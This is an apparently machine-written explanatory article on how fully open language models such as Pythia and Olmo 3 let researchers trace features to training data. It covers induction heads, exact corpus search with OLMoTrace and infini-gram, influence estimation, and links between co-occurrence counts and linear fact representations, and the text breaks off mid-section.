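# Fully Open Training Data and the Tracing of Language Model Features to Their Sources

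## What it means to trace a feature to its source, and what a fully open model releases

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a huge body of writing, the corpus, to set the numbers it uses to predict what comes next, called weights or parameters. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers do. They can often describe with fair confidence what some part of a model does, but they can much less often identify the training text that produced it. For most models, nobody outside the company can even try, because the company keeps the corpus private. A few developers publish the corpus along with the weights, and most of what anyone knows about how particular text shapes the inside of a model comes from those developers' models.

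Induction heads show why it is difficult to trace a feature to its source. A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, so after "A B ... A" it raises the probability of "B". If a story has introduced Ngozi Okonkwo and the name Ngozi appears again, an induction head makes Okonkwo more likely as the next word. Tracing the head to its source means finding the training text that led the model to learn this behavior.

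The weights don't settle it, and the reason lies in how training works. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token from the ones before it, and shifts all the weights slightly so that the right tokens would have been more probable. The finished weights are the random starting values plus all of those shifts:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

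For the Pythia models, $T$ is 143,000, and each $\Delta_t$ combines the effects of 1,024 stretches of text. Someone who downloads $\theta_T$ has only the total of these shifts, not the individual values. Each shift also depends on the weights at the time, so the same page affects the model differently early and late in training. Careful study of the head will show how it matches and copies, but not whether the repetition came from song lyrics, source code or legal boilerplate.

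Researchers with access to the training corpus have got further. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored Pythia's training samples for their effect on induction heads. The highest-scoring samples were highly repetitive text, much of it LaTeX (the typesetting language of mathematics papers) and XML (a markup format for data). When they retrained small models without those samples, the heads formed later, and when they repeated the samples, the heads formed sooner. The heads ended up about equally strong either way, so those samples affect how quickly the heads form, while the ability itself seems to come from text in general. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, took a statistical approach and found that the emergence of induction heads depends heavily on how often pairs of neighbouring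 tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

### Features and the stages of training

As a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to and represents something recognisable in the text, such as French, sarcasm or the names of rivers. Features are less clearly defined than attention heads, which are parts of the architecture and whose number the designers choose.

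Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network fitted to the model's activations. The SAE converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original from it. Because so few entries are active at once, each one often responds to a single kind of thing, and a researcher can label it by reading the passages that activate it. Fitting the SAE differently produces a different list, so a traced feature may partly reflect the SAE rather than the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, lists the weak theoretical basis of such methods among the field's unsolved problems.

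Training has three stages. Pretraining, the longest, uses bulk text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues on a smaller mix that the developers choose for quality or for particular skills. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples of desired answers or pairs of answers with one marked as better. During training, the developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A feature can appear or change at any stage, so its source might be a web page, a maths problem that another model wrote, or a pair of answers used in post-training.

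### Three kinds of source document

People use "the source of a feature" for at least three different things, and it pays to give each its own name.

- A matching document is a training document that contains the same words as something the model wrote.
- An activating document is one on which a given feature responds strongly.
- An influential document is a training document whose removal or repetition would have changed the feature or the behaviour.

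A document can match a model's output without activating the feature being traced. Suppose a model has a feature for lighthouses and, when asked for a sea story, writes "the keeper lit the lamp at dusk". A text search of the corpus takes seconds to find those exact words in a temple caretaker's memoir. The memoir is the matching document, but it contains no lighthouse, and the lighthouse feature stays near zero throughout.

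The feature responds most strongly to a magazine article on how Fresnel lenses project a beam out to sea, so that article is the activating document. But the article was only used in the final week of training, long after the feature had formed, and leaving it out would not have changed the feature.

The influential document is a coastguard's table of several thousand lights, with their positions and flash patterns, that appeared early in training. Without the table, the feature would have formed much later or merged with a general feature for towers. But by the end of training the feature hardly responds to the table, because the model handles rows of coordinates with other features.

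Someone who found only the memoir, or only the article, could easily believe they had found where the feature came from.

The three kinds of document also differ in what researchers need to find them. Finding a matching document requires the training text and a search index. Finding an activating document requires some text to run the model over, but it needn't be the model's own training text. A stand-in corpus, meaning a public collection used in place of the unpublished one, will often contain good examples. The direct test for an influential document is counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again with chosen examples removed, repeated or altered. Retraining takes so much compute that most researchers estimate influence instead. Methods that score training examples by how much they contributed to something the model does are called training data attribution. The best-known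 tool is the influence function, a formula that uses gradients (the direction in which each example pushes the weights) to estimate how the model would differ if one example had counted for slightly more or less.

### What a full release contains

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, but its training data are unpublished. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say such a release should include the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. They consider six scientific uses of language models and conclude that open weights are enough for five. For the sixth, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), they answer "sometimes", because the work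 may also require the data or the training code.

Explaining a model seems to require its training data only sometimes. The weights are enough to work out how an induction head copies a token, but explaining why the model has one takes more. The data can also matter for some questions that don't appear to be about data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points to experiments in which people trained open-weight models by reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives a reward for good answers. Rewards unconnected to correctness can seem to work as well as real ones if the hidden midtraining data already contained the test questions, which is hard to rule out without seeing the data.

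A fully open model is released with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights, and each of these allows a different kind of research.

- The text itself lets anyone search for a phrase, as people do with OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 (2025) built to link a model's output to its training text. It also lets them count how often a fact occurs, or run the finished model over its own corpus to see what sets off a feature.
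- The exact mix and order of the batches shows which documents the model really read, how many times, and at which step.
- Checkpoints date things. If a feature is missing at step 4,000 and present at step 5,000, the order of the batches narrows down what the model was reading in between.
- The training code and settings let someone restart from a checkpoint and carry on with altered text, which is how most counterfactual retraining gets done at a bearable cost.
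- Post-training data make it possible to ask about manners as well as knowledge. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used its data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

The combination of released items matters more than any one of them. Chen and colleagues needed all of Pythia's training corpus, data order, random seeds and training settings for their retraining experiments.

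Researchers compare fully open models to the model organisms of biology, such as *E. coli*, fruit flies and mice, because many laboratories can study the same one, repeat each other's experiments and build on the results. For Sharkey and colleagues an ideal model organism for interpretability would have open training data and a training process that others can replicate. (AI safety researchers also use the phrase for a model that somebody has deliberately trained to misbehave, with a hidden backdoor for instance, and that is the sense in Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*. It is a separate idea.)

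### Pythia and the Pile

Pythia is the older of the two releases that most of this research uses. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Later researchers also use two smaller models, with 14 million and 31 million parameters. All of these models were trained on the Pile, a public English-language corpus. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) lists the corpus's 22 sources, which include Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and arXiv.

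Each of the eight sizes has two versions, one trained on the original Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version, all sizes trained on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens in batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained network, ten more within the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps. They also published a script that reconstructs any batch, so a researcher can read the text a model was trained on at any step.

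The team tried the simplest form of counterfactual retraining themselves. They changed most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones, then retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run from a late checkpoint. The models' scores on a test of gender bias fell.

Using Pythia's known data order takes some care. The full Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, and the standard models were never trained on roughly a tenth of it, so Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who studies data effects to count with their script instead of with the raw corpus. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. The second pass covered the same documents cut into different sequences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of its results because the model's checkpoints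 and the published data order may not have matched.

Pythia is also dated. *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's November 2026 announcement of a small-model suite on the same plan, notes that the largest Pythia model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Pythia had no post-training stage either. It is good for studying induction heads, which form early and in tiny models, but of little use for studying features for abilities it never acquired.

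### Olmo 3 and Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, released its first OLMo models in 2024 with Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens. Ai2's *Open Language Model* page also lists the code that produced the data and more than 500 checkpoints per model. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters and with a new dataset for each stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues give separate figures for the pool, which is everything the team collected and cleaned, and the mix, which is what they drew from the pool for training.

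| Stage | Dataset | Pool | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 | 9.31 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion (the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion) |
| Midtraining | Dolmino | 2.19 trillion tokens | 100 billion per run |
| Long-context extension | Longmino | 639 billion tokens | 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) |
| Post-training of the "Think" models | Dolci | | about 2.3 million worked answers, 200,000 preference pairs, 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts |

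Long-context extension is a short extra stage that trains the model to handle long documents. "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, and Dolci has separate datasets for the versions that don't.

The mix differs from the pool in its proportions as well as its size. Web pages shrink from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens, while code from GitHub grows from 137 to 409 billion because the team repeated it. For web text, they repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In their example, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% is included seven times. A document in the Dolma 3 pool may therefore have been used in training seven times or not at all, so searching or counting in the pool does not show what the model was trained on.

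Ai2 publishes both pools and mixes, though Ettinger and colleagues describe the mixes as reconstructions of the data sampled during training. The order in which the model read its data is also less simple than in Pythia. Ai2 made the 32B base model by averaging the weights of two midtraining runs with different random seeds, and later averaging three checkpoints from the end of the long-context stage, so no single sequence of batches leads to the finished model.

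Some sources of Olmo 3's features also lie outside the release. By the team's labels, more than half of the midtraining tokens are synthetic, and other language models wrote or rewrote much of that text. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into quiz questions, and Qwen2.5 wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. A researcher can trace an Olmo 3 feature to one of those questions and read it. If GPT-4o mini wrote the question, the researcher can't trace its wording back to that model's training data, because OpenAI has not published it.

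The other limit is the cost of retraining. Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which the team says cost $2.75 million. Everything needed to repeat the run without a few of the documents is public, but few groups could pay for it even once. Chen and colleagues retrained much smaller models, with 14 to 160 million parameters.

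## Searching the training text for what a model wrote

The simplest way to use a published training corpus is to search it for the exact words the model wrote. A word processor searches a document by reading it from start to end. Reading trillions of tokens that way for every query would take far too long, so the fast tools do most of the processing beforehand, by sorting the corpus.

### How exact search works

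Suppose the whole corpus is these twelve words:

> the keeper lit the lamp and the keeper slept until the dawn

A twelve-word text has twelve suffixes, each starting at a different word and running to the end. The suffix array lists their starting positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from that word on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the keeper slept until the dawn |
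| 2 | 12 | dawn |
| 3 | 2 | keeper lit the lamp and the … |
| 4 | 8 | keeper slept until the dawn |
| 5 | 5 | lamp and the keeper slept … |
| 6 | 3 | lit the lamp and the … |
| 7 | 9 | slept until the dawn |
| 8 | 11 | the dawn |
| 9 | 1 | the keeper lit the lamp and the … |
| 10 | 7 | the keeper slept until the dawn |
| 11 | 4 | the lamp and the keeper … |
| 12 | 10 | until the dawn |

The computer stores only the starting positions, since it can read the text from the corpus. Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase in consecutive rows. Rows 9 and 10 both begin with "the keeper", so the phrase occurs twice, at words 1 and 7. To find these rows, the program looks at the middle row, checks whether the phrase comes before or after it, discards the wrong half and repeats. This takes at most four steps for 12 rows and about 40 for 500 billion.

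In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a search engine on this principle and indexed five trillion tokens of public text, including the Pile and the first version of Dolma. Their index sorts tokens instead of words and uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Building it for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Counting how often a phrase occurs in that corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a phrase of 1,000 tokens takes hardly longer than a short one.

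The engine's basic operation is the FIND query, which returns the block of rows that begin with a given phrase. If the phrase isn't in the corpus, the block is empty, but FIND still returns the position where the phrase would have gone. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this position to find the longest match from a given word with a single search for the entire rest of the answer, instead of searching for one word, then two, then three, until the count drops to zero.

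If the model wrote "the keeper lit the lamp and slept until noon", FIND looks for all nine words, fails, and returns the gap between rows 8 and 9. Row 8, "the dawn", shares only the first word with the answer. Row 9 shares the first six, "the keeper lit the lamp and". No other row can share more, because if one shared the first seven, every row between it and the gap would too, including the row right beside the gap. The program therefore only has to inspect the two rows on either side of the gap.

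It then repeats the query from the second word of the answer and finds "keeper lit the lamp and". It drops this match because the one it already has contains it, and it drops the matches from the next four starting words for the same reason. The query from the seventh word finds a new match, "slept until". The nine-word answer needs nine queries, and the computer can run them all at once because none depends on another.

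### From an answer to a list of documents

On Ai2's public chat page, a user can press a button below the model's answer, and OLMoTrace highlights phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and lists the documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the index covered 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of that is pretraining text, with 1.6 billion tokens from post-training. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes in total, and Ai2 kept it on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk.

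The program works in five steps. The numbers below are for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the team's tests.

**1. Find the maximal matching spans.** A span is a run of consecutive tokens in the answer. It counts only if it appears in the training data, does not begin or end in the middle of a word, does not continue past a full stop or line break, and does not lie inside a longer span that meets the same conditions. An answer of 458 tokens has 105,111 possible spans, but 458 searches are enough, one for each starting position.

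**2. Keep the least probable spans.** Most matches are phrases like "at the end of the", which no user wants to see traced. For each span $s$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the program multiplies together how common each token is in the training data:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i)$$

This is the span unigram probability. The program keeps the spans with the lowest values, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. For a 458-token answer, 5% is 22.9, so it keeps at most 23 spans.

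A span can have a low value because it is long or because it contains rare tokens. Suppose each of the five tokens in "at the end of the" accounts for one in 50 tokens in the corpus, and each of the three tokens in a technical phrase accounts for one in 100,000. The first span has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the second $10^{-15}$, so the technical phrase ranks ahead even though it is shorter. The team first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

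**3. Retrieve the documents.** For each span, the program fetches up to 10 snippets of training text that contain it, choosing at random if there are more than 10. With 23 spans, that makes at most 230 snippets.

**4. Merge.** Overlapping spans become one highlight, and snippets from the same document become one entry in the list.

**5. Rank by relevance.** The program scores each document with BM25, a standard keyword formula that scores a document higher for containing the query's words, especially words that few other documents contain. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer. A highlight's colour is stronger when its best document scores higher, so a strong colour means that some document with that phrase shares much of the conversation's vocabulary.

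Almost all of the waiting time comes from the disks. Ai2 had split the index into 12 pieces, and for each token in the answer the program makes about 40 lookups in every piece. Each lookup takes two disk reads, which makes 960 reads per token and about 440,000 for the whole answer. At the disks' top rate of 80,000 reads a second, this would take 5.5 seconds. The team measured an average of 4.46 seconds for the first three steps, over 98 conversations from internal use of the models.

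### How relevant the documents are

For the same 98 conversations, a human expert scored the top five documents found by an early version of the tool, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in subject and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. The team found that GPT-4o's scores correlated with the expert's at 0.73, and then used GPT-4o as the judge to guide further changes. By GPT-4o's scores, the early version averaged 1.73 for the first document and 1.28 for the top five, and the final version averaged 1.82 and 1.50.

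Liu, Blanton and colleagues report no human scores for the final version, and since they tuned the program using GPT-4o's scores, some of the gain may be specific to GPT-4o's scoring. Even by those scores, only 55% of the top five documents were relevant (a score of 2 or 3). The scores measure relevance to the topic, so a document can score 3 without having had any effect on the model.

The team gives three examples of what people might do with the tool:

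- The model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the phrase in at least ten documents, and the user could open one, see which website it came from and decide whether to believe it.
- A story in the style of Tolkien contained "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.
- The model solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. One line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the post-training data.

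The Space Needle example is convincing because checking a claim requires only a document that a person can read and judge. The other two examples are weaker evidence of where the model learned something. Many fans must have typed the line about an adventure, so a matching document may not be the model's source. A model that has learned the formula for combinations could write out the calculation without having seen this particular case.

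Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution that the matches are lexical, and that users should not read the documents as having caused the answer or as citations supporting it. Ai2 has been less careful in its publicity. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, quotes the Olmo 3 announcement, in which Ai2 promised that people could use OLMoTrace to see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

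Willison, a software developer, tested OLMoTrace by asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The biography falsely described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and a former Anthropic employee. OLMoTrace traced the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a Matt Hall, and none of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison. This is only one prompt from one user, but the failure is instructive. The model may well have learned to write conference biographies from pages like the one about Hall, but such pages can't explain the false claims, which a reader would most want explained. The results also don't show whether Hall's page had any influence on the model's output.

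### Matches that taught the model nothing

Short matches are common even in human-written text. Liu, Min and colleagues took documents that the Pile's makers had held back from its training portion, and removed any training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For each token in the held-back documents, they measured the longest unbroken run of text ending just before it that also appeared in the training portion. The median run was six tokens. The training portion held 360 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what OLMoTrace searches, so chance matches in OLMoTrace should be longer.

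The filter on span probability removes many of these, but it treats tokens as if they occurred independently. "Statute of limitations" therefore looks much rarer than it is, because its words are uncommon separately and nearly always appear together.

Rare phrases are better evidence, though human authors share them too. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and colleagues used infini-gram to study self-published bestsellers. They counted an expression as rare if it appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's snapshot of the web. Such expressions covered 43.2% of the text in the 100 highest-earning books where a detector found substantial AI-written text, and 37.6% in the 100 highest-earning books where it found none. The difference may be real, but human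 authors evidently produce most of this overlap without a model. Chakrabarty calls the matches "circumstantial evidence" that supports a detector's score.

Researchers can test more directly whether matches matter by deleting them and training again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They first collected 50-token passages for which a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the other 25 exactly. They found about 150,000 for their 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them word for word.

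An exact search of the original corpus would have found real copies of those passages, but the model could produce the passages without them. The team checked a few at random and each time found near-duplicates that had passed the filter because of small differences. Deleting every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage brought the figure down to about 1%. The remaining passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

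The same experiment also gives exact search some support, because deleting the exact copies stopped the model from completing at least 60% of the passages. An exact match of 25 tokens is much stronger evidence of a source than the six-token matches that turn up in anybody's writing. But the team deleted all the copies at once, so the experiment doesn't show that any single document was responsible.

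Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, largely because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. If a phrase comes from a page with 30 copies, OLMoTrace will show up to ten of them, and removing any one copy from the training data would probably change the model very little.

### Influence without matching words

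The opposite error is missing a document that shaped the answer but is worded differently. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues gave already trained models extra training on garbled copies of a text the models had never seen. In one version, the team replaced about half the tokens of a recent tweet with random ones, differently in each copy. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could then complete the original tweet word for word, although an exact search of the copies would have found only scraps of it. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case often worked as well, because this changes the tokens.

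The garbling was deliberate, but ordinary text can have similar effects. A model could learn a fact from a paraphrase, a table or a page in another language. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared ways of finding the training text behind an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, was better than the best gradient-based method at finding text that states the fact. But the text that states a fact and the text that influences the model's prediction were not always the same. The two overlapped more in better models, so keyword search may become a better guide to influence as models improve.

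### Other ways to search a corpus

Some tools find text that is similar to the query as well as exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist". The number of possible variations grows rapidly with the length of the query, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

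The team used SoftMatcha 2 to look for exam questions that had leaked into a training corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The looser search added 36, and inspection showed that 29 of these were real leaks, such as the same arithmetic problem with different numbers. This addition is useful but small. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would also miss most paraphrases.

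Models often copy the structure of a computer program but change the names in it. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, imitated this by replacing some of the repeated names in code fragments with random strings. Each new name breaks an exact match, so they consider exact search inadequate for code that a model has adapted to a new setting. Their program first uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar snippets, then ranks those by how many short runs of characters they share with the fragment. In a collection of 100,000 snippets, which is tiny compared with a training corpus, it did as well as an established plagiarism detector on fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 or more. They also note that finding a similar snippet doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

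Other tools look for exact words but make different trade-offs. *What's In My Big Data?* combines a counting program with Elasticsearch, a search engine that keeps a list of the documents containing each word. These lists help find documents that contain a combination of words, such as two names, anywhere in their text. Elazar and colleagues applied the toolkit to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Most of their analyses, including the one that found the duplicates, used only the counting program.

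*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saves disk space by storing a compressed form of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and it computes the missing entries when a query needs them. The index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas a full suffix array is several times larger than the text. The index for the Pile, Pythia's corpus, takes up 0.6 terabytes, so anyone with a large hard disk can store a searchable copy. Searches are slower than with a full suffix array. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds in the largest corpus they indexed.

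### Why a search for words can't trace a feature

These tools all take text as a query, so they can't search for a feature directly. A researcher could search for a passage that activates the feature, but the results would be documents that share the passage's words, like the temple caretaker's memoir that matched the lighthouse story. A feature for sarcasm is even harder to trace this way, because sarcastic remarks have no particular words in common.

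Searching the training text for the model's answer doesn't help trace a feature to its source either. Many features and attention heads contribute to each word, so a document that taught the model a phrase could have worked through any of them. For example, a search of Pythia's corpus for the source of the induction head that completes "Ngozi" with "Okonkwo" might find nothing, or might find pages about real people called Ngozi Okonkwo. Chen and colleagues traced such heads to repetitive LaTeX and XML, where there is no reason for the name to appear.

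## Counting in the corpus and comparing with the model's representations

Researchers who count in the corpus look for a pattern across many cases rather than the document behind a particular answer. They count how often each thing occurs in the training text, measure how the model represents it, and check whether the two are related. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts. It found that whether a model represents a kind of fact in a simple way is strongly linked to how often the two halves of such facts appear together in the training text.

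### Getting from France to Paris with one matrix

A fact in this research has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital city, Paris. When a model reads "The capital of France is", its activations at the word "France" in a middle layer form a list of numbers, $s$. Its activations at the last word in the final layer form another list, $o$, and the model computes its next word from $o$. Many layers of complicated calculation lie between the two. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result:

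$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix (a table of numbers) and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every country, so applying them to the list for Kenya should lead to Nairobi. Such a pair is called a linear relational embedding (LRE).

The researchers get $W$ from the model itself. Call the model's own calculation $F$, so that $o = F(s)$. The Jacobian of $F$ at France is a matrix that gives how fast each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. With the Jacobian $J$ at France, a first estimate for any other country is

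$$o \approx F(s_{\text{France}}) + J\,(s - s_{\text{France}})$$

This starts from the model's answer for France and corrects for how the other country's numbers differ. It is exact for France, but it works for Kenya only if the model's calculation is close to linear over the whole distance between them. To avoid depending on one country, the researchers average over eight examples:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

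An LRE is closely related to features. The model scores each candidate next word by multiplying $o$ by a fixed list of numbers for that word. If $o$ is roughly $Ws + b$, the score for "Paris" depends on a single direction in $s$. So where the approximation holds, "has Paris as its capital" is roughly a feature of the country's activations.

Hernandez and colleagues use two scores to judge an LRE. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which $Ws + b$ leads to the same next token as the full model, whether or not the model is right. Causality is the share of cases in which the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model name Cairo as the capital of France, the researchers take the list $o'$ that the model computes for Egypt and solve for the change to France's numbers that should produce it:

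$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They add $\Delta s$ to the activations at "France" and let the rest of the model run. The edit succeeds if "Cairo" becomes the top prediction. In practice, they compute $\Delta s$ with an approximate inverse of $W$ that ignores its weakest directions. Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on causality, because an LRE can score high on faithfulness just by imitating an early checkpoint that gives the same word for every subject. Causality here refers to the effect of editing the model's activations, so a high score doesn't show which training text caused the LRE to form.

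### Counting what each checkpoint had read

Merullo and colleagues studied 24 factual relations covering about 10,000 subjects and objects. Their main models were two early OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on Dolma. They tested eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training.

Counts from the whole corpus would be too high for the early checkpoints, by roughly fifty times at 41 billion tokens, when the model had been trained on about 2% of the text. The team needed the order of the batches as well as the text, and OLMo's release includes the tools to reconstruct it. They wrote a program called Batch Search, which goes through the batches in training order and records every place where one of the 10,000 names appears. With 900 processors, it covered about 2 trillion tokens in a day.

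Batch Search counts a co-occurrence when both names appear in the same training sequence. Training splits long documents into fixed-length sequences, and the model processes each one separately, so "France" on the first page of a report and "Paris" on the last may never have been processed together.

The team had no record of the batches for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, so they used the toolkit of Elazar and colleagues to count whole documents instead. This loses little accuracy for a finished model. At OLMo's final checkpoint, whole-document counts were slightly too high, but their correlation with Batch Search was 0.99. The training order matters for earlier checkpoints, which provide the most informative results.

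### Co-occurrence and linear representations

The team compared each relation's causality score with the average number of times its subject-object pairs, such as France and Paris, appeared together. The correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The causality score correlated less strongly with the model's accuracy on the facts (0.74), the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the frequency of the object alone (0.59).

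Causality was nearly always high above a certain average number of co-occurrences. The team used a mean causality of 0.9 as the cutoff, which relations passed at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Smaller models seem to need more exposure, though three models are too few to establish that. Some relations with fewer co-occurrences also had good LREs, so a high count makes one very likely but isn't required.

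The threshold was the same early and late in training. If a relation's pairs had co-occurred more than 1,000 times on average by 41 billion tokens, the relation usually had a good LRE at that point, even though the model was still poor at most things. This is evidence against the explanation that counts and linear structure are correlated only because both grow during training.

A model can recall facts by a route that a single matrix doesn't capture. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. Hernandez and colleagues had already found relations that GPT-J could recall but a single matrix didn't capture, including the one between companies and their chief executives.

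The link is also weaker outside encyclopedic facts, with a correlation of 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin. Co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of how often text conveys some of these relations. For example, a model can learn what historians do from many passages where "historian" never appears beside "researching history".

### Predicting the counts of a model treated as closed

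If frequent facts have better LREs, someone with only the weights might be able to estimate what the training text contained. Merullo and colleagues tested this by treating GPT-J as a closed model. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to OLMo-7B's LRE scores and known counts. They then applied it to GPT-J's LRE scores and checked the predictions against the Pile. A prediction passed if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so for a name that appears 10,000 times, any prediction from 1,000 to 100,000 passed. They compared these results with predictions based on the probabilities the model gave to correct answers, and with always guessing the average count.

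| Predicted count | From LRE scores | From answer probabilities | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in GPT-J's corpus | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects in OLMo's corpus | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrences in GPT-J's corpus | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences in OLMo's corpus | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The first row is the main success. In the opposite direction, fitting on GPT-J and predicting OLMo's counts, the advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. The percentages for co-occurrences are high largely because those counts cluster around their average, so a constant guess does almost as well.

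Individual predictions can be far off. With the star Arcturus as the subject, the method estimated that its constellation, Boötes, appears 974,550 times in the Pile, about 346 times the true count of 2,817. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the method predicted 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

The method might show whether a closed model was trained on a lot of text about some subject, and Merullo and colleagues suggest using it to check for particular domains, such as Java code. It can't give a usable count for one name. Using it also requires a rough idea of how much text the closed model was trained on, because the team scaled for the different sizes of the two training runs. They could measure the method's errors only because GPT-J's corpus is public.

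### Numbers

The same kind of comparison works for numbers. Language models tend to represent large numbers closer together than small ones, much as a logarithmic scale puts 100 and 1,000 no further apart than 10 and 100. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared this compression with how often numbers occur. In four documented corpora they counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 and fitted

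$$\text{count}(N) \propto N^{\alpha}$$

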